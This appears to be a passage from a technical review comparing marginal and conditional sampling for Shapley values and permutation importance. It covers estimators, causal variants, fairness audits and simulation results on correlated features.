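The second group of estimators does not fill in the missing values. A conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so any regression trained to predict $f(X)$ from $X_S$ estimates $v(S)$. The training targets are the model's outputs for real, unaltered rows. For the duplicated temperatures, those outputs equal $x_1$ whatever $k$ is, so a simple regression recovers (0.5, 0.5). The drawback is that the regression yields only an average, so there are no completed rows to check for plausibility.

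With $d$ features, training a separate regression for each set of known features takes $2^d - 2$ regressions. A single regression can cover every set if its inputs also indicate which features are missing. Olsen and colleagues train such a regression on every row under every pattern of missing features, so 1,000 rows become 254,000 with 8 features and 65.5 million with 16.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid retraining by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and predicts new rows in a single pass. They report that it was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons, but its accuracy depends on whether its synthetic training data resemble the problem. It did badly when they hid whole columns without giving it examples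 of such gaps, and they suspect that these gaps were rare in its training data.

The same property of squared error makes it possible to compare estimators when the true scores are unknown. Olsen and Christensen average $(f(x) - \hat v(S))^2$ over test rows and sets, where $\hat v$ is the estimated value function, and prefer the estimator with the lowest average. This ranks estimators but doesn't show how far the best one is from the truth, because even a perfect estimator has some error. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with correlation 0.9, a perfect estimator given only $x_1$ has an error of 0.19.

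### The number of subsets

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets, which means 1,024 sets for 10 features and about 268 million for the 28 features in a mortgage dataset that Aas and colleagues study. Olsen and Christensen used a dataset with 14 features, or 16,384 sets. They explained 162 of its rows with a separate TabPFN prediction for each set, which took about 11 hours on a graphics processor, and about three days when they averaged eight passes per prediction.

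Kernel SHAP reduces the number by sampling sets. It uses the fact that Shapley values also solve a weighted regression, in which a set with $s$ of the $d$ features has the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

With 10 features, a set with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a set with five. Sampling sets in proportion to their weights therefore uses most of the computation on the sets that matter most. This reduces the total work but adds some random error, and it does not correct errors in the conditional distribution itself.

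### Shuffling within subgroups

Permutation importance has a conditional version that needs only one distribution per feature. It replaces $x_j$ with a draw from its distribution given all the other features, instead of shuffling it freely, and then measures the increase in loss. For the model $x_1 + x_2$ with correlation 0.9, this lowers the importance of $x_1$ from 2 to 0.38, because $x_2$ accounts for 81% of the variance of $x_1$.

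Molnar and colleagues approximate the conditional draws by shuffling within subgroups. They train a decision tree to predict $x_j$ from the other features and treat the rows in each leaf as a subgroup. They then shuffle $x_j$ only within each subgroup and average the increases in loss, weighted by subgroup size. If $x_j$ is independent of the other features inside every subgroup, the shuffled rows have the same distribution as the real ones. The tree's rules also show which features the method conditioned on.

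When dependence is continuous, some of it survives inside each subgroup. Suppose one divides the rows for the model $x_1 + x_2$ into equal groups by their value of $x_2$ and shuffles $x_1$ within each group:

| Number of groups | Correlation after shuffling | Importance of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shuffling) | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Exact conditional draws | 0.90 | 0.38 |

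Using more groups brings the result closer to the exact value, but it leaves fewer rows in each group and makes the rules defining the groups longer and harder to read. Molnar and colleagues set a minimum of 30 rows per group. A standard regression tree forms groups using only differences in the average of $x_j$, so it misses cases in which the other features change the spread of $x_j$. Molnar and colleagues also use transformation trees, which compare whole distributions.

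An earlier method by Strobl and co-workers (2008) also shuffles within tree-based groups, but takes the groups from the random forest being explained. According to Molnar and colleagues, this limits the method to forests. The forest's splits are also optimized to predict the outcome rather than to make $x_j$ independent of the other features. If the forest never splits on a feature correlated with $x_j$, the groups don't account for that correlation.

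### Completing images and text

Generative infilling applies conditional sampling to images and text. A generative model fills in a hidden image region from the surrounding pixels, or a language model proposes replacements for a hidden word. One then averages the classifier's outputs over several completed versions. This avoids grey patches and broken sentences, but it relies on the generator having learned the right distribution. The generator can also add an object that was not in the original image, which gives the classifier new evidence.

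Such completed images are sometimes called "counterfactuals", but they differ from causal counterfactuals. Suppose a medical record lists smoking and reduced lung capacity. If one hides the smoking entry and fills it in from the rest of the record, the result will often be "smoker" again, because reduced lung capacity is more common among smokers. To work out what the record would show if the patient had never smoked, one must know that smoking damages the lungs, and raise the lung capacity too. Infilling keeps the other entries fixed and chooses values that usually accompany them, regardless of what causes what.

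Some methods add causal knowledge to the Shapley calculation. Aas and colleagues mention a proposal by Frye and co-workers to use only feature orders that agree with a known causal order. If $x_1$ caused $x_2$ in the product example, $x_1$ would always come first, and the conditional scores would change from (1.9, −0.8) to (2.7, −1.6).

Infilling can also restore the evidence it was meant to remove. Suppose a review contains one damning word and a demand for a refund. The film-review classifier from earlier only counts damning words, so deleting the word lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.02, which gives the word a score of 0.86. Now suppose a language model fills the gap based on the demand for a refund, and picks another damning word 90% of the time. The average probability is then $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.79$, and the word's score falls to 0.09.

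That low score correctly reflects how likely the rest of the review made such a word, but it is badly misleading about what the classifier used. This classifier relies entirely on the damning word and ignores the demand for a refund. The same thing happens when a generator fills in a new dog's face on a dog's body. Both cases repeat the problem with conditional leave-one-out on near-duplicates, and a better generator makes it worse because it restores the missing evidence more reliably.

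### Treating dependent features as one

Grouping avoids the problem by giving dependent features a single score. The method removes or reveals the whole group at once and takes any substitute values from a single data row. For the duplicated temperatures, the group's score at (1, 1) is 1 for every $k$, even with marginal sampling, because the two columns always match.

Grouping also reduces the number of sets. The 28 features in the mortgage data summarise six series of daily bank records, so treating each series as one group would leave 64 sets instead of 268 million. But marginal sampling between groups would still create mismatched rows, because one of the series is the sum of three account balances.

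Choosing the groups requires judgement. If a feature joins a group whenever its correlation with any member is at least 0.8, A and C can end up together because each correlates with B, even if their own correlation is only 0.28. Grouping can also change the scores of features outside the group. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, the group and $x_3$ each get 1/2, although the model is the same. A group score also doesn't show how the credit divides among the group's members.

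Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, keep separate scores but condition on only a few related features. For each feature $X_i$, they select a neighbourhood $\Phi(i)$ of features that depend strongly on it. They then use mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With $Q$ for the model's output, the score is

$$C_i = \frac{2U_i}{U_i + J_i}, \qquad U_i = I(Q; X_i \mid X_{\Phi(i)}), \qquad J_i = I(Q; X_i, X_{\Phi(i)}).$$

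The numerator contains the information $X_i$ adds to its neighbours, and $J_i$ is the information $X_i$ and its neighbours carry together. The score lies between 0 and 1. It uses the model's outputs on real rows, so it needs no substitute values.

For example, let $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with standard normal features, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation 0.9 and $x_3$ is independent of both. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each other's neighbours and $x_3$ has $x_1$ as its neighbour, the scores are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.72. All three features have the same coefficient, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ score lower because most of the information each provides about the output is already available from the other.

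A feature scores zero if its neighbourhood contains an exact copy of it. If two copies are in each other's neighbourhoods, both score zero, as they do with conditional leave-one-out. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from dependence alone which copy is the original.

A small neighbourhood makes the estimation easier, but if it leaves out a related feature, the score can count shared information as unique. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of an effect, because any feature that adds some information when its neighbours carry none scores 1, even if it barely changes the output. Sengupta and colleagues report the clearest gains on data to which they had added near-copies of features, and mixed results on real data.

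## Does conditional sampling correct importance or change the question?

Take the model $f = x_1$, which ignores its second input, and let the two features be standard normal with correlation 0.9. For a row at (1, 1), marginal sampling gives Shapley values of (1, 0). Under conditional sampling, someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ expects $x_1$ to be 0.9, so the value function is

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.9, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$

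and the scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.9)\big] = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.9 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.45.$$

A feature that the model doesn't use gets a score of 0.45, nearly half the credit. Its score is $\rho x_2/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so for this row it would be 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.5 for an exact copy. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model in which an unused feature's conditional score is as high as that of a feature the model uses, and concedes that spreading credit this way "can feel unnatural". Researchers disagree about whether conditional sampling corrects a mistake here or answers a different question.

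### Why an unused feature might deserve credit

Aas and colleagues developed their conditional estimators because they saw Kernel SHAP's independence assumption as a source of error. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional sampling more fully in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that because many formulas can give the same predictions on real data, as the duplicated temperatures showed, the formula is a poor guide to what the model depends on. In their view, a score should reflect the information in each feature, as conditional scores do.

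They also derive what conditional scores become when the model is good. If its predicted probabilities match the true ones, then

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

so each feature gets credit for how well it predicts the outcome. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores averaged over the data.

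Another of their tests used an isolation forest, a tree-based method for spotting outliers. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The isolation forest classified every row correctly. It should flag an outlier because the first five features disagree with the other fifteen. But with marginal sampling, those five failed to get the five highest scores for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling made far fewer such errors.

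The failure comes from the substitute values. Suppose a calculation keeps the fifteen normal features and fills in the first five from a random row. Half the time that row has the opposite hidden value, so the filled-in row is an outlier. The forest flags it before the five odd values enter the calculation, so they get less credit when they do. This is good evidence against marginal sampling for models that respond to unusual combinations. It doesn't apply to $f = x_1$, whose output is correct for any combination.

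### Why the score might have to be zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal sampling is correct and that replacing it with conditional sampling makes attributions worse. They distinguish the features of a person or object in the world from the values entered into the model. An applicant's income and postcode may share a cause, but entering a different income doesn't change the postcode the model receives.

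The program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what outside. In the notation of causal inference, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the inputs in $S$ by hand. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function. Conditional sampling answers what one should expect after observing $x_S$, and observing one feature changes one's beliefs about the others. For $f = x_1$, setting the second input to 1 has no effect on the output, so Janzing and colleagues would give it zero.

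The argument is valid for the question it addresses and requires no knowledge of real-world causes, but it doesn't make the filled-in rows any more realistic.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion from axioms. Their Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that can never change the model's output. The usual justification of the Shapley value includes a similar rule, but it applies to features that never change the value function $v$. In our example $v(\{2\}) = 0.9$, so the second feature changes $v$, and its score of 0.45 breaks no rule of the original theory.

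They illustrate the problem with a lasso model of diabetes progression in 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional sampling gave the other seven nonzero scores. Some of that credit probably came from the estimator, which conditioned on exact matches in the training data. If a patient shares no feature value with any other patient, this estimator gives all ten features equal scores regardless of the model. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have produced this result for every patient. The $f = x_1$ example shows that unused features still get credit even when the conditional distribution is known exactly.

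### An objection to both sides

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional sampling a catch-22. Against marginal sampling, they describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Sampling that column independently almost always breaks the relation, so the scores depend on the model's outputs for rows unlike those it was trained on. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real rows but appeared fair because they behaved differently on the altered rows that Kernel SHAP uses.

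One objection to conditional sampling is that its scores depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Adding an exact copy of $x_2$ to the $f = x_1$ example changes the conditional scores from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), even though the model still uses only $x_1$. With nine identical columns in place of $x_2$, the score for $x_1$ falls to 0.19, and the nine unused columns get 0.81 in total. Marginal sampling gives $x_1$ the full score of 1 in every case.

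Kumar and colleagues also object that the Shapley value divides the credit for a product of independent, mean-zero features equally among them, however different their values are. Both kinds of sampling produce this equal split.

No sampling scheme can always use only realistic inputs, give unused features zero scores, and satisfy completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, and consider the functions $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. Their outputs are equal on every real row, so a method that uses only those outputs must give both functions the same pair of scores. If unused features must get zero, $x_2$ gets zero because $f$ ignores it, and $x_1$ gets zero because $g$ ignores it. The scores then sum to zero, but the prediction usually differs from the average, so completeness fails.

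### Checking a model for a protected attribute

Suppose $x_2$ is an attribute, such as sex, that the law or company policy forbids a model to use. If the auditor wants to know whether the model $f = x_1$ responds to $x_2$, the marginal score of zero for $x_2$ is the right answer. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional score could lead someone to accuse a model of using an attribute it never reads.

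But a model can discriminate without using the attribute directly. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero because other features supplied the same information. The two models had similar conditional scores, which better indicated that little had changed for the people affected.

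A conditional score can miss direct use, however. Consider the model $x_1 - 0.82x_2$, again with correlation 0.9. It subtracts 0.82 for each unit of the protected attribute, and the marginal score at (1, 1) is −0.82. The conditional calculation for $x_2$ is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.08 - 0) + (0.18 - 0.262)\big] \approx 0.$$

Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$, which offsets the penalty. The same offset occurs in every row where the two features are equal. An auditor who relied on the conditional score for these rows would clear a model that directly penalises the attribute.

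One can also look for proxies without conditional sampling. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an audit that trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the model's Shapley values. If this classifier does better than chance, the Shapley values differ between groups, even when the groups have the same rate of favourable decisions. For $f = x_1$ the marginal scores are $(x_1, 0)$, and the first has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute, so the audit would detect the proxy.

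In a model this simple, the audit amounts to checking whether $x_1$ predicts $x_2$. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can identify proxies. None of these checks shows whether the proxy is a legitimate criterion. In Ferrara's example, a model correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be relevant to the job.

For this task, an auditor would do best to report the marginal score as a test of direct use and to test for proxies separately, because a single conditional score mixes the two.

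### Learning which measurements matter in nature

Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients to test which scores better answer the biologist's question of which genes are associated with a drug response. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, defined an artificial drug response as the sum of their expression levels plus noise, and trained a lasso model to predict it. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores.

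When the lasso keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the others, marginal sampling assigns the dropped genes zero importance. Conditional sampling assigns them some importance because they are correlated with the gene that was kept, so it can help identify a true cause that the lasso dropped.

Conditional sampling can't show which gene is the cause. Suppose the response depends only on $x_2$, but the lasso has selected $x_1$, so the model is proportional to $x_1$. At (1, 1), the ratio of the conditional scores is 0.55 to 0.45, the same as if $x_1$ had been the cause. The biologist learns that both genes deserve a laboratory test, which is often the purpose of a screening study.

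The result also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, marginal scores recovered more of the true genes. This change worked about as well as switching to conditional scores. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

Conditional scores still come closer to this target in principle, since for a near-perfect model they measure how well features predict the outcome. Marginal scores can be hard to interpret here. In a network that Frye and colleagues trained to predict the age of abalone from closely related weights and lengths, marginal sampling assigned one measurement a large negative share of the model's accuracy. But a biologist needs more than association, and a nonzero conditional score doesn't prove even a simple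 association. The suppressor from earlier had a conditional score of −0.25, although it carries no information about the outcome by itself.

### Proposals that add causal knowledge

Two proposals try to divide credit by using what people know about causes among the features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but change how much each order of features counts:

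$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big],$$

where the weights $w(\pi)$ sum to 1. To favour root causes, they give weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) keeps all the feature orders and changes the value function. It sets features by intervening in the world, so the effects pass on to other features. If education affects occupation, setting education also changes the likely occupation. A feature can therefore receive causal credit indirectly, through other features that the model uses. Janzing and colleagues also set features by intervention, but they intervene on the program's inputs, where changing one input has no effect on another.

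For $f = x_1$ at (1, 1), the scores depend on why the features are correlated:

| Source of the correlation | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| A hidden common cause | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) |
| Each influences the other | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |

In the second row, the asymmetric method always adds $x_2$ first, so $x_2$ scores 0.9 for the information it carries about $x_1$. In the third row, setting $x_2$ by hand would not change $x_1$, so the causal score for $x_2$ is zero. The asymmetric method has no order to impose in that row, so it returns the ordinary conditional scores.

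All these scores describe the same model and the same data distribution, so the differences come entirely from the causal assumptions. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for both methods, explains that both need at least a partial causal order, with features of unknown order grouped together. The causal method also requires the user to say, for each group, whether a hidden common cause affects it, which can't be determined from correlations alone.

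Rough knowledge of the causal order can still be useful. In another model of census incomes, Frye, Rowat and Feige assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Frye and colleagues attribute about 3% of the model's accuracy to sex. This is informative for an audit of proxies if the assumed causal order is right. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

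Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the features as independent factors, because the two kinds of sampling would then agree. The same difficulty arises, because there is more than one way to choose the factors. If we replace our two features with $x_1$ and the leftover $x_2 - 0.9x_1$, which are independent, the scores are (1, 0). If we instead use $x_2$ and the leftover $x_1 - 0.9x_2$, $x_2$ gets 0.9 and the leftover gets 0.1. These are the asymmetric scores for the two causal directions, so choosing the factors amounts to making a causal assumption.

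### Staying near the data

A different compromise, used in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), still intervenes on the program's inputs but uses only plausible rows. The data manifold is the region where real rows lie. The simplest version draws missing values as marginal sampling does, then discards every completed row outside that region.

For $f = x_1$, suppose the region is the earlier band, where the two features differ by at most 1.34. This band contains 99.73% of real rows. With $x_2 = 1$ known, the accepted values of $x_1$ lie between −0.34 and 2.34 and average 0.56. The scores are (0.72, 0.28). Halving the band's width leaves 87% of real rows inside and changes the scores to (0.57, 0.43).

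Discarding rows that fall outside the data requires no causal order, but it does require choosing a boundary, and the unused feature's score depends heavily on that choice. Rare rows could instead be given less weight, but then the weights have to be chosen. The proof with exact copies also applies here: if the method excludes every row in which the copies differ, it must either give credit to an unused feature or produce scores that don't add up to the prediction.

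### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is factual. One can measure whether marginal sampling produces impossible rows, which depends on the data, and whether those rows distort the scores, which depends on how the model behaves on them. The accuracy of an estimated conditional distribution is also a factual matter, as is the direction of causation between two features, although finding that direction may take a real-world experiment.

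Several experiments offered as evidence on whether an unused feature deserves credit assume the answer. Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional sampling on linear models, including models trained on smartphone measurements of human movement. They took the true contribution of a feature to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. This is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so any difference under conditional sampling counted as an error by definition. The tests therefore measure how far apart the two sets of scores are but cannot establish which set is right.

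The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues has a similar limitation. They trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But the model's log-odds are linear, so a feature's marginal score equals the change the test measures. The result confirms that marginal scores suit this question if applicants can change one feature without changing the others. Even then, as with the earlier single-feature models, an applicant can't tell from a positive score whether raising the value further would help.

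Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is true of the 0.45 only while the purpose of the score is unspecified. For an applicant who needs to know what to change, the 0.45 is wrong. People often use these scores without deciding what they are for. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and co-workers in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

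## Simulations on tabular data with a known answer

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses both the distribution of the features and the rule that turns them into an outcome. The experimenter can then calculate the correct score and measure how far a method's score is from it. The result still depends on which score the experimenter treats as correct.

### Permutation rankings in forests and networks

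Hooker and Mentch, in the 2019 version of their paper, compared permutation importance with the coefficients of a known linear rule. Ten features each lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are ever correlated. They drew 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

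With independent features, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. At correlation 0.9, the linear regression still did so, but the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$ too. Permutation importance in a linear rule is proportional to the squared coefficient, so $x_9$ should score 44% higher than $x_1$. Where $x_1$ ranked above $x_9$, its importance must therefore have risen by more than 44% relative to that of $x_9$.

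The permutation importance of $x_1$ in the true rule is the same at every correlation, so a change of target can't explain this shift. The shift is an error in estimating that importance, and Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to extrapolation.

Larger samples only partly corrected the ranking error. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample from 100 to 5,000 rows. Counting from the least important feature, the pair's correct average rank is 4. In small samples, any correlation caused the pair to rank above the features with coefficient 1. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the pair's average rank fell as the sample grew and never dropped below 5.

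They also tried four alternatives on samples of 200 rows: conditional permutation, dropping the feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and replacing it with conditional draws and retraining. Apart from random variation, all four produced the same ranking in every type of model, and they ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower at correlation 0.9.

In the linear regression, as in the earlier examples at this correlation, the score of $x_1$ falls to about a fifth of its value under independence. It then ranks below $x_7$, which has half its coefficient, because $0.2 < 0.5^2$. This ranking suits someone who wants the added value of each column, but someone who wants the coefficients would find $x_1$ too high with ordinary shuffling and too low with any of the four alternatives. The alternatives also take more work, since they require a new model for each feature, a conditional distribution,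 or both. Borgonovo and colleagues report that their conditional version of permutation importance also reduces extrapolation.

### The distance between two targets

Aas and colleagues treated conditional Shapley values as the correct answer. In their simplest experiment, three standard normal features have the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, the outcome is their sum plus a little noise, and the model is a linear regression. They trained it on 2,000 rows, explained 100 new ones, and repeated this ten times, measuring the mean absolute error between the estimated and true scores. At every correlation above 0.05, Kernel SHAP, which assumes independent features, did worse than all the conditional estimators.

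For this model, one can calculate the error of the independence assumption directly. With all coefficients equal to 1, each marginal score is simply $x_j$, and its average distance from the conditional score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(2\rho + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\right)\sqrt{\frac{3(1-\rho)}{\pi}}.$$

| Correlation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

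For comparison, the average size of a marginal score is 0.80. The error grows quickly at first, peaks at a correlation of about 0.65, and then shrinks. As the three features become copies of one another, both kinds of sampling divide the prediction equally among them, because the model gives all three the same coefficient. In the earlier example $f = x_1$, with one unused correlated feature, the error is $0.40\rho$, so it grows until the two features are identical. The effect of a given correlation therefore depends on how the model divides its weight among the correlated features.

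The regression is almost exactly right everywhere, so $x_j$ correctly describes the function's response relative to the average, and these errors don't show that marginal sampling failed at its own task. If Aas and colleagues had treated those values as the truth, a perfect conditional estimator would have made the errors in the table. The same asymmetry appears in their experiments with ten features, where the tenth plays no part in the outcome, yet a marginal score of zero for it counts as a mistake whenever the features are correlated.

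Most of the simulations below also use a conditional target, so marginal methods score worse partly because they estimate a different quantity. Comparisons between conditional estimators are fairer because these share a target.

### Which conditional estimator wins

In the hardest experiment by Aas and colleagues, ten features have skewed distributions with many extreme values. The outcome is a sum of step functions of nine of these features. The model is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

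| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, assuming independence | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Similar training rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows for up to three known features, copula otherwise | 0.236 |
| Similar rows for up to three known features, Gaussian otherwise | 0.199 |

The best estimator's error is 83% lower than Kernel SHAP's. Part of the gap comes from the difference in targets, and part may come from the trees' outputs on impossible rows, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, did no better here than assuming independence, although its developers said it accounts for some of the dependence.

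The Gaussian estimator was generally the most accurate when the features were normally distributed, but using similar training rows worked better when the rows formed two separate clusters, especially if the clusters were far apart. The combined method takes about as long as ordinary Kernel SHAP if the user fixes in advance how similar the rows must be, but tuning that setting from the data takes much longer.

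Olsen and Christensen ran a harder test of the interactions. They used eight normally distributed features, with correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$ between features $i$ and $j$, and an outcome that combines cosines with two pairs of interacting features. They fitted a smooth model to 1,000 rows and explained its predictions for 250 others, with $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9.

Estimators that assume a normal or nearly normal distribution had the lowest errors, but the data fitted their assumptions. When Olsen and Christensen replaced the normal features with skewed ones from a Burr distribution, those estimators became notably less accurate. Among the more flexible methods, those that generate missing values did best at low correlations, but TabPFN beat them at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. Simpler regressions did worse than TabPFN because they couldn't represent the interactions.

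Using one TabPFN pass per prediction instead of eight cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds on a graphics processor, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Changing the training sample to 100 or 5,000 rows didn't alter the overall conclusions. TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in steps.

The earlier comparison by Olsen and colleagues had similar results. As Olsen and Christensen describe it, training a separate regression for each set of known features was usually more accurate than training one for all sets. The regressions also worked best when they were similar to the model being explained, such as a tree-based regression for a forest.

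That advice also matters on real data, where Olsen and Christensen compared estimators by their squared error in predicting the model's output. For a neural-style smooth model of the abalone data with eight features, TabPFN's error was about 3% lower than the variational autoencoder's, and it took four minutes instead of about 12 hours. For a random forest trained on wine data, TabPFN's lowest error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forest regressions and 0.145 for assuming independence. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN slightly worse than tree-based regressions here, but the gap looks larger than that. The forest regressions took over nine hours and TabPFN about half an hour, although on different hardware.

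The abalone model was a projection pursuit regression. Like a small neural network, it adds up smooth curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. TabPFN is better suited to such smooth functions than to the step functions a forest produces.

### An unused feature that scores 1.28 or 0

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) runs marginal and conditional sampling on the same data and compares each with its own target. The model is $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, with five standard normal features. The first two have correlation 0.8 and the others are independent, so $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$ even though the model doesn't use $x_2$.

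The scores describe the whole dataset rather than one prediction. They apply the Shapley formula to the variance of the model's output that a set of features explains, an approach known as SAGE. The term $2x_1$ has variance 4. Someone who knows only $x_2$ can explain $0.8^2 \times 4 = 2.56$ of it, and someone who already knows $x_1$ learns nothing more from $x_2$. The conditional scores are therefore

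$$\Psi_1 = \tfrac12\big[4 + (4 - 2.56)\big] = 2.72, \qquad \Psi_2 = \tfrac12\big[2.56 + 0\big] = 1.28.$$

Marginal sampling gives $x_1$ an attribution of 4 and the unused $x_2$ an attribution of 0. The independent feature $x_3$ gets 1 under both marginal and conditional sampling. Under conditional sampling, $x_2$ ranks above $x_3$, even though the model uses $x_3$ and not $x_2$.

Gnasso drew 60 samples of 500 rows and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score, a range that should contain the true score in 95% of repeated samples. The conditional interval for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 samples, while the marginal interval excluded it in 5%, about the rate expected when the true score is zero. On average, both estimators came close to their targets, 1.28 for the conditional score and 0 for the marginal one. More data would narrow the intervals but would not reduce the difference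 between the targets.

### Confidence intervals for correlated features

The conditional intervals were less reliable than those detections suggest, containing the true score in only 77% of samples for $x_1$ and 70% for $x_2$. Gnasso examined this further by varying the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the model $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, again with 500 rows. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true score.

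| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 92% | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| $x_2$ | 95% | 90% | 78% | 68% |
| $x_4$, unrelated and unused | 98% | 92% | 87% | 97% |

With 60 samples per column, differences of a few percentage points may be chance, but the drop for the correlated pair is too large for that. At correlation 0.9, larger samples made the intervals for $x_1$ worse:

| Rows | Intervals containing the true score | Actual standard deviation of the estimates | Average standard error reported |
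|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The intervals narrowed, but the estimates varied almost as much as before. According to Gnasso, this happens because $x_2$ nearly determines $x_1$ at this correlation, which violates an assumption of the standard error formula.

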